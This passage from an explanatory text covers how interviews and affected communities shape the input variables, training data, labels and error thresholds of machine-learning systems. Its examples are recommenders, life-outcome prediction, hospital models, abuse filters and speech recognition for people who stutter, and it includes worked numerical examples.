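| Decision trees, behaviour and reason | 91% | 31% | 40% |

Bénédict and colleagues see this as confirmation that the reason matters for dissatisfied users, but the evidence is weak. Judging from the figures, only about 6% of respondents gave the lowest rating, so a model that never predicted dissatisfaction would have been right about 94% of the time. With the reason added, logistic regression gave fewer false warnings but also found fewer of the dissatisfied people. The decision trees improved on both measures, but by less than the results varied between test sets.

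The effect may have been weaker because Videoland had far less data, with only a few hundred answers for some of the reasons. The survey's timing may also have hidden an effect, since people rated the homepage after a few seconds while the model used behaviour from the whole visit. The multi-level model is another possible cause. In the Videoland paper, it gives each reason its own baseline but gives scrolling the same weight for every reason, so in the invented example it would still predict 60% for every cell. Spotify's version probably let the weights vary too, because a separate baseline for each reason is nearly the same as the global model's adjustment and could hardly explain a 20% gain. However, Bénédict and colleagues describe their models as exactly aligned with Spotify's.

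### Using a reason that the system has to guess

A live system rarely has data on why someone is using it, because most people never answer a survey. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) reviewed 85 papers on recommending items according to a person's current purpose and found that systems usually have to infer that purpose from behaviour.

A service can partly avoid guessing why someone is using it by showing several lists at once, each suited to a different reason. According to Jannach and Zanker, this is common, and Netflix, Spotify and Amazon all do it. It suits both people who want saved music and people who want to discover more, but it doesn't help the company interpret their scrolling afterwards.

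Another option is to predict the reason and pass the prediction to a second model. *IntentRec* (2024) describes a system for Netflix that infers the purpose of a visit and uses it to predict what the person will choose next. The second model should account for the uncertainty in the first prediction. In the invented example, suppose someone has scrolled a lot and the first model estimates a 70% chance that she wanted saved music and a 30% chance that she wanted to discover something. Her predicted chance of being satisfied is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%. If her reason were known, the prediction would be either 40% or 80%, so much of the benefit found with survey answers may disappear when the reason has to be predicted.

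A guess at the user's reason for visiting adds no new information about the visit if it is based on the same clicks that the satisfaction model already uses. It may still help, because the system can learn from the survey answers which patterns of clicks go with which reasons, and a simple model might not find those patterns without the answers. If the guess is used to choose what to show, the system must also make it within the first few seconds, before most of the informative behaviour has happened.

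Many of the systems that Jannach and Zanker reviewed use no named reasons. Instead, the model creates hidden categories, which may not match anything people want. Interviews are of little use in checking a category that nobody can describe. A short list of reasons in users' own words makes the system easier to check and explain, although somebody has to write a new list for each service.

Jannach and Zanker cite an online shop's field test in which purchase rates rose markedly when the recommender changed its strategy to suit the customer's assumed purpose. This result is better evidence than a prediction score, but purchase rates measure what the shop wants, and a customer who came only to compare prices might not consider an extra purchase a success.

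### Forty families and a poor prediction

In *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018), the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge wrote that they planned to interview families with unexpected outcomes, hoping to discover important factors that nobody had measured. The challenge was a 2017 contest based on surveys of more than 4,200 families. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models predicted poorly, whether they used conventional statistics or machine learning.

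Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) published the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. The 40 families interviewed included some whose child's grades the best model had predicted well, for comparison with those it had predicted badly. Each interview had two interviewers. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, which made it harder to steer the family towards a convenient explanation. The second interviewer knew the grades and asked follow-up questions at the end.

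Grades ran from 1 to 4, and the model used information collected up to age nine. The names in the table are pseudonyms.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews revealed | Why the model lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games | It happened after the last measurement |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave the family a lot of support | The survey had not measured her social network |
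| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out | The most negative answer about their relationship was "not very close" |

Hennessey's case suggests improving an existing variable. The survey asked about her relationship with her mother, but a child who felt slightly distant from their mother would have given the same answer. Another answer option might have distinguished the two.

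### Error that more training cannot remove

Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences between people who have the same values on every input variable. The model must give them all the same prediction, so it can't be right about everyone. Learning error is the squared gap between that prediction and the group's true average.

Suppose only four children have a certain set of values, and their grades are 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their average grade is 3.0, but the model has learned to predict 2.8.

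- Irreducible error: (1.0² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.0²) / 4 = 0.625
- Learning error: (3.0 − 2.8)² = 0.04
- Average squared error: 0.625 + 0.04 = 0.665

A better algorithm could reduce the error by at most 0.04. The rest is irreducible only as long as the variables and the target stay the same, so a new variable could reduce the error by more than that. If the two children with the best grades had a helpful neighbour and the other two did not, recording this would split the group into two pairs, with average grades of 3.75 and 2.25, and the irreducible error would fall to 0.0625.

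Each new variable divides the children into smaller groups, whose averages are harder to learn. With only 1,000 variables, a model with a weight for each variable and each pair of variables would have 500,500 weights to estimate, and the Challenge supplied data on 2,121 children for training. Collecting data on more children reduces only learning error, while adding variables reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error. Lundberg and colleagues used the interviews to help identify sources of both types of error, but did not estimate how much each type contributed to the model's total error.

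This helps explain why a telling story may not lead to a useful variable. Lola's network may well have changed her life, but few other children may have one like it. Suppose one child in 100 has such a neighbour, the neighbour raises that child's grades by 0.7 points, and grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. The variable would then explain 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.7² ≈ 0.005 of a variance of 0.49, raising R² by about 0.01 even if the survey measured it perfectly. Another child told the interviewers about a landlord who built him a home gym, and another about a wealthy family who mentored him. Each of these would need its own variable, unless one question could cover them all, such as "Which adults outside your home help you?"

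Stories also make causes look more certain than they are. Another child may have an equally devoted neighbour and poor grades, but nobody thought to ask that child about neighbours. Events that happen after a prediction is made, such as Charles's move to the basement six years later, cannot improve it. In the clinic, a patient's brother might get a new shift the evening before her appointment. A text message asking "Can you still come?" could collect that information in time.

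### A hospital model redrawn after interviews

Ziemek, Hoge and colleagues (2023) used interviews to revise a causal model before fitting it to data. They had drafted the model, which describes how factors influence one another, from earlier research. It was for a study the Washington State legislature had asked for on how hospital staffing affects patients. For *Stakeholder perspectives on factors influencing acute care patient outcomes*, they interviewed 38 people from 19 hospitals about what the draft lacked.

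Because of the interviews, the team separated community characteristics from hospital characteristics. Participants explained that patients often stay longer because no nursing home has a bed for them, especially in rural areas. If a model leaves this out, a rural hospital's long stays may look like the result of poor staffing. Participants also wanted the model to distinguish temporary nurses from permanent ones. At 18 of the 19 hospitals, participants said nurses took over the work of missing colleagues, such as therapy assistants or social workers. Two hospitals with the same number of nurses per patient may therefore provide quite different amounts of nursing.

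Some suggestions were hard to measure. Participants agreed that some patients, such as those with dementia or aggressive behaviour, need more care than their diagnosis indicates, but did not agree on how to record this.

The 38 participants were 23 executives and administrators, 10 directors and managers and only five members of care teams. None took part as a patient. Frontline staff were often unavailable because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Ziemek and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shifted attention from patients' needs to the way hospitals organise nursing. A patient might have suggested other variables, such as whether anyone responded to the call bell. The interviews changed the model, but the paper does not test whether the revised version explains or predicts outcomes better than the draft.

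Suggestions can also get lost between the interview and the model. For *Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2020), researchers interviewed IBM staff to help predict which customer support cases would escalate. They gave the staff's remarks short names resembling input variables, then grouped the names by the kinds of support data available. This gets from a transcript to a model efficiently, but it leaves little room for remarks about things nobody records. The researchers also checked the result with IBM staff, although the customers would have known best why they lost patience.

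*Development and initial evaluation of a clinical prediction model* describes a similar filter in a project that did consult patients. The model predicts which people with a first episode of psychosis will not respond to treatment. Its developers considered 22 candidate variables and met with groups of patients and clinical experts. They kept seven that were in both of their datasets and that the expert panel had ranked as most important. A variable that mattered to patients could therefore enter the model only if two earlier research projects had recorded it and the experts agreed. This may be unavoidable when a team has to use old data, but the team should list the suggested variables it rejected so that the next study can collect data on them.

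### Variables that people want left out

People may object that a variable is irrelevant, that they have no control over it or that it is none of the institution's business. Each objection calls for a different response.

When people object that a variable is irrelevant, they are partly making a factual claim, which a team can test by checking whether the variable predicts the outcome. Participants in the hospital study, for example, doubted the case mix index, a standard measure of how varied and how ill a hospital's patients are, because it leaves out much of what makes patients hard to care for. But a variable may predict the outcome well and still seem irrelevant to the decision, as gender does when an employer chooses between job applicants.

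Objecting to a variable because people cannot control it is a moral objection, and better accuracy does not answer it. A patient cannot change the bus timetable, and may think it unfair to get a worse appointment because of it. She might be glad if the clinic used the timetable to offer her a later appointment, but angry if the clinic used it to double-book her slot. The interviewer should therefore ask about a particular use, since a question about the variable alone may produce an objection that applies to only one use.

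Objections about privacy often concern who will see the information. In Datey and Zytko's study of dating apps, one woman would have let the software read her social media accounts, but would not have let other users read them. A clinic may be able to satisfy such an objection by storing less detail. If it needs to know whether a patient can arrive by nine, it can store a yes or no without recording whose car she comes in.

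Deleting a variable may achieve much less than people expect, because other inputs can act as proxies, meaning that they carry some of the same information. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with one appointment each, and 200 of them need an interpreter. Those 200 miss 40% of their appointments, and the others miss 20%. Some patients object to having language as an input to the model, so the clinic deletes that variable. The only input left is whether the patient booked in person or online.

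| | Needs an interpreter | Does not | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked in person | 160 | 160 | 30% |
| Booked online | 40 | 640 | 21% |

In this example, the way patients book does not itself affect whether they miss appointments. People who book in person miss more only because half of them need an interpreter, compared with 6% of those who book online. If the clinic double-books every slot with a predicted risk above 25%, it will double-book 80% of the patients who need an interpreter and 20% of the others. The deletion also raises the predicted risk from 20% to 30% for the 160 people who book in person and speak the clinic's language.

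The clinic could delete the booking method too, but the model would then predict 24% for everyone and be useless. In a real model with dozens of inputs, many may each carry a little information about language. A team can find out how much of this information remains by training a second model to predict the deleted variable from the other inputs. If the second model predicts it well, the deletion has probably changed little.

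Without a record of who needs an interpreter, the clinic could not calculate the 80% and the 20%. It would see only that people who book in person miss more appointments, which sounds harmless. The clinic could keep the variable in a separate file that the model never uses and that only the person checking for bias may open. Patients who object to the clinic holding the information at all will not accept this. The clinic could then ask a sample of volunteers whether they need an interpreter, though volunteers may differ from the patients who refuse.

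Interviews may also reveal that the problem lies outside the input variables. If patients who need an interpreter miss appointments because the reminders come only in English, the clinic should translate the reminders. In another example, the scheduler that Shanklin and colleagues tested removed a racial gap in waiting times without any change to the model's inputs.

### Comparing models with and without the variable

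A team can test any variable that interviewees suggest by comparing versions of the model trained with and without it. The team should decide which groups of people to compare before looking at the results. The interviews can help the team choose them, because they often reveal who might experience the variable differently.

Suppose the clinic wants to add the time since each patient last confirmed a phone number, because interviewees said they had missed reminders after changing their SIM cards. It tests the model with and without this variable on 2,000 later appointments, 400 of them with patients who need an interpreter. The table gives false alarms as a share of the appointments that patients kept.

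| | Squared loss without | Squared loss with | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an interpreter | 0.220 | 0.230 | 60 of 240 (25%) | 84 of 240 (35%) |
| Does not | 0.158 | 0.148 | 128 of 1,280 (10%) | 90 of 1,280 (7%) |
| All patients | 0.170 | 0.164 | 188 of 1,520 (12%) | 174 of 1,520 (11%) |

Overall, the variable improves the predictions and reduces false alarms, but patients who need an interpreter get worse predictions and many more double-bookings. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and add the variable.

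To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the team should also count the appointments on which the two versions disagree. Suppose that, among the 240 appointments kept by patients who need an interpreter, the new variable created 30 false alarms and removed six. If the variable made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. With a tenth as many appointments, the variable might create three false alarms and remove one, which could easily happen by chance. The calculation treats appointments as independent, so the evidence is weaker if a few patients account for many of them.

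The same comparison shows how much worse the model's predictions would be without a variable that people object to. If removing it raises the loss from 0.164 to 0.165, the clinic has little reason to insist on using it. If the loss rises a lot, the clinic can show patients the figures and ask whether the better predictions justify using the variable. The comparison requires data on the variable, and a team that doesn't already have that data should not collect something patients consider private just to find out whether it would help.

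In the phone example, the table does not show why the new variable leads to wrong predictions about patients who need an interpreter. The clinic could interview some of the patients behind the 30 new false alarms. One might say that the number belongs to a daughter, who has never confirmed it with the clinic but always passes on the reminders. The clinic could then record whose number it has for each patient and run the comparison again.

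## Choosing and labelling the training data

A model with well-chosen input variables will still learn the wrong patterns if its training cases are unrepresentative or mislabelled. Affected users can often say whose cases are missing, which sources misrepresent what happened, what a label should mean and who knows enough to apply it. It is fairly easy to record whether a patient came to an appointment, since a receptionist can see who is there. Labelling is harder when it requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a post is abusive or whether a pause in speech is a stutter.

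### A filter for people who receive abuse

*The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data for Uli, a browser tool that can hide abusive posts from the person who installs it. The team wanted Uli to recognise abuse of women and of sexual and gender minorities in India. Interviews and focus groups held between July and October 2021 with more than thirty activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia shaped the data in several ways.

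| What participants contributed | Effect on the data |
|---|---|
| They would accept a filter that hides too much | A broad definition of abuse |
| Platforms leave up abuse that breaks none of their rules | The definition covers such posts |
| English in India mixes in words from other languages | Indian English became a language of its own, beside Hindi and Tamil |
| Lists of slurs and offensive phrases | Search terms for collecting posts |
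| Abuse depends on who wrote a post, to whom and when | Later, separate labels for different recipients |
| Much of the abuse consists of images and videos | None: the dataset contains only text |

Participants accepted over-filtering for certain kinds of speech, such as hate speech, which makes sense for a personal tool. If Uli hides a harmless post, only one reader misses it, whereas a platform that deletes the post hides it from everyone. A platform that trained its own filter on the Uli data would be adopting a definition that people had accepted for a personal tool. Arora and colleagues report no interviews with people whose posts a filter might wrongly hide.

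### Finding 8,000 posts among 1.3 million

The team collected about 1.3 million public tweets from 2018 to 2021 by searching for slurs the activists had supplied, tweets by known abusers and replies to influential women. Most of the tweets were still not abusive. The team had the budget to label about 8,000 posts in each language, and a random sample of that size would have contained very little abuse.

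The team therefore used several existing models for detecting offensive language, misogyny or hate speech to score each post from 0 to 1, then sorted the posts into ten bands by average score. For English and Hindi, it drew 1,000 posts from each of the four middle bands, where the models' scores were inconclusive or conflicting, 400 from each of the two extreme bands, and 800 from each of the other four. Some bands had too few Tamil posts, so for Tamil the team drew 4,000 from each half of the scale.

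This approach can still miss abusive posts. If an unknown account abuses a little-known woman in words that no activist listed, the post will probably not be among the 1.3 million.

Selecting for abuse also makes it look more common than it is, and a model trained on such a sample will overestimate the risk elsewhere. A developer can correct for this with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

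corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of abuse in real use / odds of abuse in the training data)

Suppose 40% of the training posts are abusive, but only 5% of the posts a user sees are. If the model gives a post a 60% chance of being abusive, its odds are 1.5. Correcting for the difference in the share of abusive posts gives odds of 1.5 × 0.053 / 0.667 ≈ 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. The correction assumes that the abusive posts in the training data resemble the ones the user receives. Interviewees can help to check this by describing the abuse they get.

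### One label becomes two

Four researchers on the team, all of marginalised genders, spent three months labelling batches of posts and refining the guidelines. They tried detailed categories such as threats, sarcasm and body shaming, then settled on asking only whether a post was gendered abuse and whether it was explicit or aggressive. Most of the annotators would be activists with other work to do, so the task had to be short.

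The activists then practised in pairs. Each pair labelled a hundred posts, discussed their disagreements and repeated the exercise two or three times. Some annotators had misunderstood the guidelines, and others had imagined different contexts. The team had replaced every user's handle, presumably for privacy, so annotators could not see whom a post addressed. An insult such as "you useless liar" might seem merely rude to someone who pictures a male politician receiving it, but like gendered abuse to someone who pictures a young woman journalist.

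The team therefore split the first question in two. Annotators now said whether a post would be gendered abuse if it was not directed at a person of a marginalised gender, and whether it would be gendered abuse if it was directed at such a person. A claim that women are unfit for politics is gendered abuse in both cases, but the insult above might be gendered abuse only in the second, since the annotators regarded any hate speech directed at a person of a marginalised gender as gendered abuse. For 6,058 of the 23,266 posts in the final dataset, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently. A single label would not have shown which recipient the annotator had in mind.

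The split dealt with only one missing fact. The dataset still doesn't record the relationship between writer and recipient, the rest of the conversation, or any threat the recipient faces offline.

The new questions may also have confused annotators, who had to judge both whether a post was abusive whoever received it and whether it was abusive when a woman received it. A yes to the first question implies a yes to the second, but annotators answered yes to the first and no to the second 1,035 times. Four of the 17 annotators in the breakdown gave 848 of these contradictory answers. The paper's final list of questions seems to attach each explanation to the wrong question, and a similar mix-up in the guidelines could have caused the contradictions. A team can guard against such errors by having its labelling software flag contradictory answers on the first day.

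### What the Uli labels can support

Twenty annotators started and sixteen stayed to the end. They had experienced abuse or worked with people who had, and at least a third were Muslim or Dalit (the group ranked lowest by the caste system). All but one, who asked for anonymity, are co-authors of the paper. About 80% of the posts had only one annotator each. The agreement figures in the table come from the other posts and use Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

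| Question | Agreement: English | Hindi | Tamil | Model's F1: English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse if not directed at a person of marginalised gender | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Abuse if directed at such a person | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The F1 scores, averaged over the yes and no answers, are for XLM-T, a language model pretrained on Twitter posts. It did better than IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, on every question. The team trained both models on posts labelled by one annotator and tested them on posts labelled by several, taking the majority's answer as correct.

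In all three languages, annotators agreed least about posts directed at a person of marginalised gender. The label for these posts used the broad definition that the interviews had encouraged, which may suit users' needs better but be harder to apply consistently. Tamil had the highest agreement and the best model results, but its posts and annotators differed from the other languages', and Arora and colleagues could not say which of these differences mattered.

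The F1 scores show that a model can learn these activists' judgements fairly well. To find out whether their labels protect users better than other people's, a team would have to train a second model on labels from outsiders and let users compare the results. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study by Waseem, in which systems trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels.

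### ALTO catches more abuse but flags more harmless posts

A random sample can contain almost none of the cases a team needs. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier dataset in which only 17 of 45,000 posts from Kenya were gender-based abuse. At that rate, a team would have to label more than 900,000 posts to find 370 abusive ones, roughly the number of abusive Swahili posts in ALTO.

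The ALTO team worked with civil society organisations in Jordan, French-speaking West Africa and Kenya. These organisations ran tip lines instead of interviews, and people could forward abusive posts to them through WhatsApp, Telegram or Facebook Messenger. Some regions sent in far fewer posts than others, so the organisations also supplied keywords for searching X (formerly Twitter). This produced 19,136 items in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. The team had annotators label 3,022 of them, mostly items that a model had flagged as uncertain or unusual, which reduced both the cost and the amount of abuse the annotators had to read.

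Each language had two annotators and an expert who settled disagreements, all of them women from the region. They met the researchers after each of the first two batches, and these meetings changed the definition. For example, some posts insulted men with slurs normally used for women. The group decided to label such posts as gendered but usually not as gender-based abuse, because they did not target a woman or a gender minority.

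The team then trained new models on ALTO together with older datasets. The next table compares one of these models, trained on all three languages, with the existing detector that caught the most abuse in each language.

| | Abuse caught: existing | Abuse caught: new | Harmless posts about gender flagged: existing | Flagged: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 69% | 84% | 17% | 59% |
| French | 75% | 88% | 60% | 79% |
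| Swahili | 47% | 82% | 33% | 75% |

The new model caught much more abuse, but also flagged most of the harmless posts that mentioned gender. In one of them, the writer used reclaimed West African slang to complain that a man had taken her for an "easy girl". Models trained for a single language were less extreme. The French one caught 79% of the abuse and flagged 45% of the harmless posts about gender, which was better than the existing detector on both measures.

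These percentages probably overstate the models' performance, because the experiments left out posts on which the annotators had serious, unresolved disagreements. The new models also did worse on older datasets in which abuse was rarer. The share of the French model's warnings that were correct fell from 70% on ALTO, where 45% of French posts were abusive, to 36% on a dataset where 3% of posts were abusive.

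The false alarms matter more if people often mention gender harmlessly. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, including 4,500 drawn at random. Between 24% and 35% of the random comments in each country referred to gender. Of those whose stance the annotators agreed on, 82% were neutral or positive.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how a Swahili filter would treat 1,000 comments about gender, of which 180 are abusive and 820 harmless. The existing detector would hide 84 abusive comments and 271 harmless ones, while the new model would hide 147 abusive and 615 harmless. These numbers are only illustrative because the studies define harm differently and cover different platforms. Some Uli participants might accept a personal filter that hides more harmless comments in order to hide more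 abusive ones. But if a platform deleted everything the new model flagged, most of the deleted comments would be harmless, including messages of support for women.

### Speech recorded by people who stutter

Speech recognition software makes three to four times as many word errors on stuttered speech as on other speech, partly because developers have few recordings of it. Many of those recordings come from people reading aloud in a laboratory. *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that people may not feel comfortable stuttering openly in front of listeners who have never stuttered.

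In 2023, StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, recorded 50 hours of Mandarin speech from 72 people (Li and Wu, 2024, *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering*). Two volunteers who stutter held video calls with 70 others. They talked for half an hour about the participant's life and experience of stuttering, and the participant then read out 200 voice commands. Anyone who identified as a person who stutters could take part, including people who usually hide it.

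Of the 70 participants, 21 stuttered only mildly in conversation, compared with 47 when reading commands. The number who stuttered severely fell from seven to four. A dataset of people reading aloud would therefore have made stuttering look milder than it is in conversation. The method also introduced a distortion, because the volunteers could ask participants who read too fluently to stutter on purpose.

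The community also decided what a correct transcript should contain. Other datasets often mask or omit stutters, but StammerTalk kept every repetition, for accuracy and to affirm that stuttering belongs in human speech. This choice affects a model's measured accuracy. Li and Wu tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on the conversations and measured its errors per character against two versions of the transcripts.

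| Correct transcript | Mild stutter | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without repeated words and fillers | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| With everything the person said | 12.5% | 17.4% | 31.3% |

Most of the extra errors were omissions, because Whisper tended to drop the repetitions. Whether this is a fault depends on what the transcript is for. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026), people who stutter said they mainly wanted a smart speaker to understand the content. But one woman, whose stutter an interviewer had once mistaken for incompetence, wished she had an accurate record of it. Tang and colleagues put repeated sounds in brackets, so that a developer can keep or remove them using the same transcript.

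*Our Collective Voices* reports that training speech recognisers further on the StammerTalk recordings helps reduce their bias towards fluent speech. The recordings are also useful for testing, since a test set containing only fluent speakers would not reveal this bias.

### When the annotators have never stuttered

Sep-28k, a large English dataset, contains about 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. The people who labelled the clips were trained but apparently did not stutter. For *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025), two researchers who stutter reviewed the labels of 2,621 clips and changed more than a quarter of them.

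Tang and colleagues compared the original and revised labels for five kinds of stutter, such as repeated sounds and blocks (where the speaker gets stuck). The original annotators had marked 939 stutters that the revised labels left out, and had missed 352 that the revised labels included. Sridhar thought the annotators had followed rigid rules, such as counting every "um" as a stutter, whereas he listened for strain in the voice. The revision prioritized clips on which all the original annotators had agreed, so they probably shared many of these mistakes.

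People who stutter also disagree with one another about labels. In a workshop, Sridhar heard a brief block where Wu heard only repeated sounds, even after they replayed the clip. Some speakers also corrected the labels on their own recordings. One said that a passage sounded like repetition, but she knew she sounded that way during a block. Other annotators, even those who stutter, could not have known this. Her knowledge is also of limited use for training a model that receives only sound, unless the recording contains some trace of the difference.

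The way a team prepares recordings can hide evidence from any annotator. Annotators could not always tell "um" from "I'm" in a three-second clip. Software that divided longer recordings into passages of speech sometimes left silent blocks outside those passages, so annotators who listened only to the passages missed them. Tang and colleagues now remind annotators in their guidelines to listen beyond the marked passages.

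### Who should label, and what to do when they disagree

The best reason to use affected people as annotators is that they notice things other people miss. They may also be the right people to decide what counts as harm, particularly when the system is meant to protect them. In each of these projects, they improved the definitions as they worked, which would be less likely if a company sent finished guidelines to strangers.

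However, a small group of annotators cannot represent everyone affected. Most of the Uli annotators came from big cities and were active in campaigns for gender and sexual rights. A village schoolgirl whose classmates abuse her online may notice different insults. ALTO recruited only women, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out other people who face gender-based abuse. StammerTalk recruited through its own WeChat account, and *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) reports that 48 of the 55 contributors who answered a survey were under 35. Most had already had therapy, joined a support group or received other help with stuttering.

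Annotation can also be distressing. Before they began, ALTO's annotators received training in recognising trauma and limiting their exposure, and the team excluded posts that revealed private information when it published the dataset. Uli's annotators could skip any question or leave the project. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people who stutter in both the United States and China wanted developers who collect their speech data to explain how they would use it, keep in regular contact and provide strong privacy protection.

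These burdens help explain why the datasets are small. StammerTalk's 50 hours of speech took nearly a year to record, while Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours. A small dataset can still be enough to adapt an existing model or reveal its failures, as ALTO and StammerTalk show, but some categories may contain very few cases. ALTO's experiments used only 13 Swahili examples to test the detection of posts that expose private information.

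A team can instead divide the labelling between people who stutter and people who do not. A commercial company's annotators, who do not stutter, labelled the StammerTalk recordings free of charge after the volunteers trained them. Rong Gong, a StammerTalk leader who stutters, then reviewed every label. This was much faster than having people who stutter do all the work, but it made the dataset depend heavily on one man's judgement.

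Developers need to handle disagreement among annotators separately, because a majority vote hides it. Suppose three annotators read a post with a phrase that insults Dalit women in one region. Two don't recognise the phrase and mark the post harmless, while the third marks it abusive. The majority label is 0, the same as if all three had found the post harmless. If the developer keeps the individual answers, the model can learn to predict the share of annotators who object, which here is one third. A user who wants a strict filter could then hide every post with a predicted share above 0.3, while a user who wants a looser one could choose 0.6.

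Arora and colleagues and Koch and colleagues published the annotators' individual answers. For 362 comments in GENDIS, a majority of annotators thought the comment referred to gender, but there was no majority on whether it did so positively, negatively or neutrally. Of these comments, 306 came from Nigeria. One ambiguous phrase was "man must hustle", which can be a description of men's lives, praise for their effort or an instruction on how to behave. If a developer gave each of these comments a single label, the model would be trained as though the annotators had agreed.

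But a dissenting answer is sometimes a mistake. A few Uli posts accidentally went to the same annotators more than once, and five of those posts received different labels each time. Wu suggested replacing the vote with a series of reviews, in which a second person checks the first person's labels and a third checks the second's. An experienced reviewer can then preserve a correct minority answer, but the last reviewer has the most power, so the team should keep the earlier labels.

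Before hiring annotators, a team could ask affected people and trained outsiders to label the same 300 posts. If the outsiders match the affected people on explicit threats but miss half of the coded insults, the team can have the outsiders label the threats and save the affected people's time for the insults. The team should also show some of the posts to people who write about gender without abusing anyone, because the filter might wrongly hide their posts.

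## Setting the objective and the cost of errors

A filter for abusive messages estimates how likely each message is to be abusive. Someone has to decide how high the estimate must be before the filter hides a message, and the right level depends on how bad it is to miss an abusive message or hide a harmless one. The people who receive the messages know most about that. But if a woman tells an interviewer that missing a threat is worse than hiding a joke, a developer still needs to know how much worse it is in order to choose the level.

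### Turning "worse" into a threshold

Let c_FP be the cost of hiding a harmless message (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of showing an abusive one (a false negative). If a message has probability p of being abusive, hiding it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of hiding it is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of showing it is p × c_FN. The filter should hide the message when showing it would cost more:

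p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing an abusive message is four times as bad as hiding a harmless one, the system should hide messages whose probability of being abusive is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. At exactly 0.2, hiding and showing the message both have an expected loss of 0.8. Losses of 10 and 40 would give the same threshold as 1 and 4, because only the ratio matters.

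In this invented example, a developer tries two thresholds on the same batch of messages.

| Threshold | Abusive messages missed | Harmless messages hidden | Total cost if a miss is twice as bad | Total cost if a miss is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 140 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 110 | 160 | 210 |

The lower threshold catches 35 more abusive messages but hides 90 more harmless ones. It is better than the higher one only if missing an abusive message is more than 90/35, or about 2.6, times as bad as hiding a harmless one. If the ratio is exactly 2.6, a threshold between the two, at 1 / 3.6 ≈ 0.28, would be better than either.

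The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the messages with an estimate of 20% are abusive. If only 5% of them are, hiding one has an expected cost of 0.95 and showing it only 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 would hide far too many messages. A model trained on posts that a team selected for abuse will overestimate the probability of abuse in this way until someone corrects for the selection. The rule also treats all abusive messages as equally harmful. A message that names the recipient's street is much worse than a crude insult, so a team might use a higher ratio for threats if the model can tell them from insults.

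A developer can also apply the ratio during training by multiplying the loss on each abusive message by four. A message with a 20% chance of being abusive then gets a score of about (0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5, and the filter can act at 0.5. If the team also lowers the threshold to 0.2, it counts the ratio twice, and the filter hides every message with a real probability above about 6%, as though missing an abusive message were 16 times as bad as hiding a harmless one. Changing only the threshold is usually simpler, because the team doesn't have to retrain the model and can set a different threshold for each user.

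### Asking for the ratio

Interviews can establish which mistake is worse and why, but they seldom produce a number. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Many participants thought that weighting each fact about a patient came closest to how they decided. When asked about the weights, though, they could only say which facts counted for more.

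The interviewer can get the missing number with a structured question, for example, "To catch one more threat, would you let the filter hide one harmless message? Two? Five? Ten?" Someone who accepts four but refuses five has a ratio between 4 and 5, which puts the threshold between 0.17 and 0.20, precise enough for most purposes. Half the participants should hear the numbers in descending order, in case the first number influences the answer.

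The interviewer can then check the answer by showing the person how many errors each filter makes. Someone with a ratio of 4 should prefer the filter that misses 25 abusive messages and hides 110 harmless ones. If she chooses the other filter, she may have pictured the hidden harmless messages as jokes when she gave her ratio and only now thought of job offers. Her explanation could lead the team to add a folder where she can look through hidden messages, which would make false positives less harmful and so justify a lower threshold.

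### Cutting speakers off or replying late

A voice assistant has to detect when a user has finished speaking. If it stops listening too soon, it cuts the user off, and if it waits too long, every reply is late. Pauses make this detection especially difficult for people who stutter. Bleakley and colleagues interviewed 11 people who stutter and had them keep three-week diaries about using a smart speaker at home. Participants reported that the device timed out before they had finished, that some sounds were hard to say and that they felt social pressure around others.

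In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple followed this up with a survey of 61 people who stutter. Of the 59 who had used voice assistants, 36 gave being cut off as a reason for not using them more. One respondent said the device "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse". A cut-off can therefore make the next attempt harder, as well as taking up time when the user has to repeat the request.

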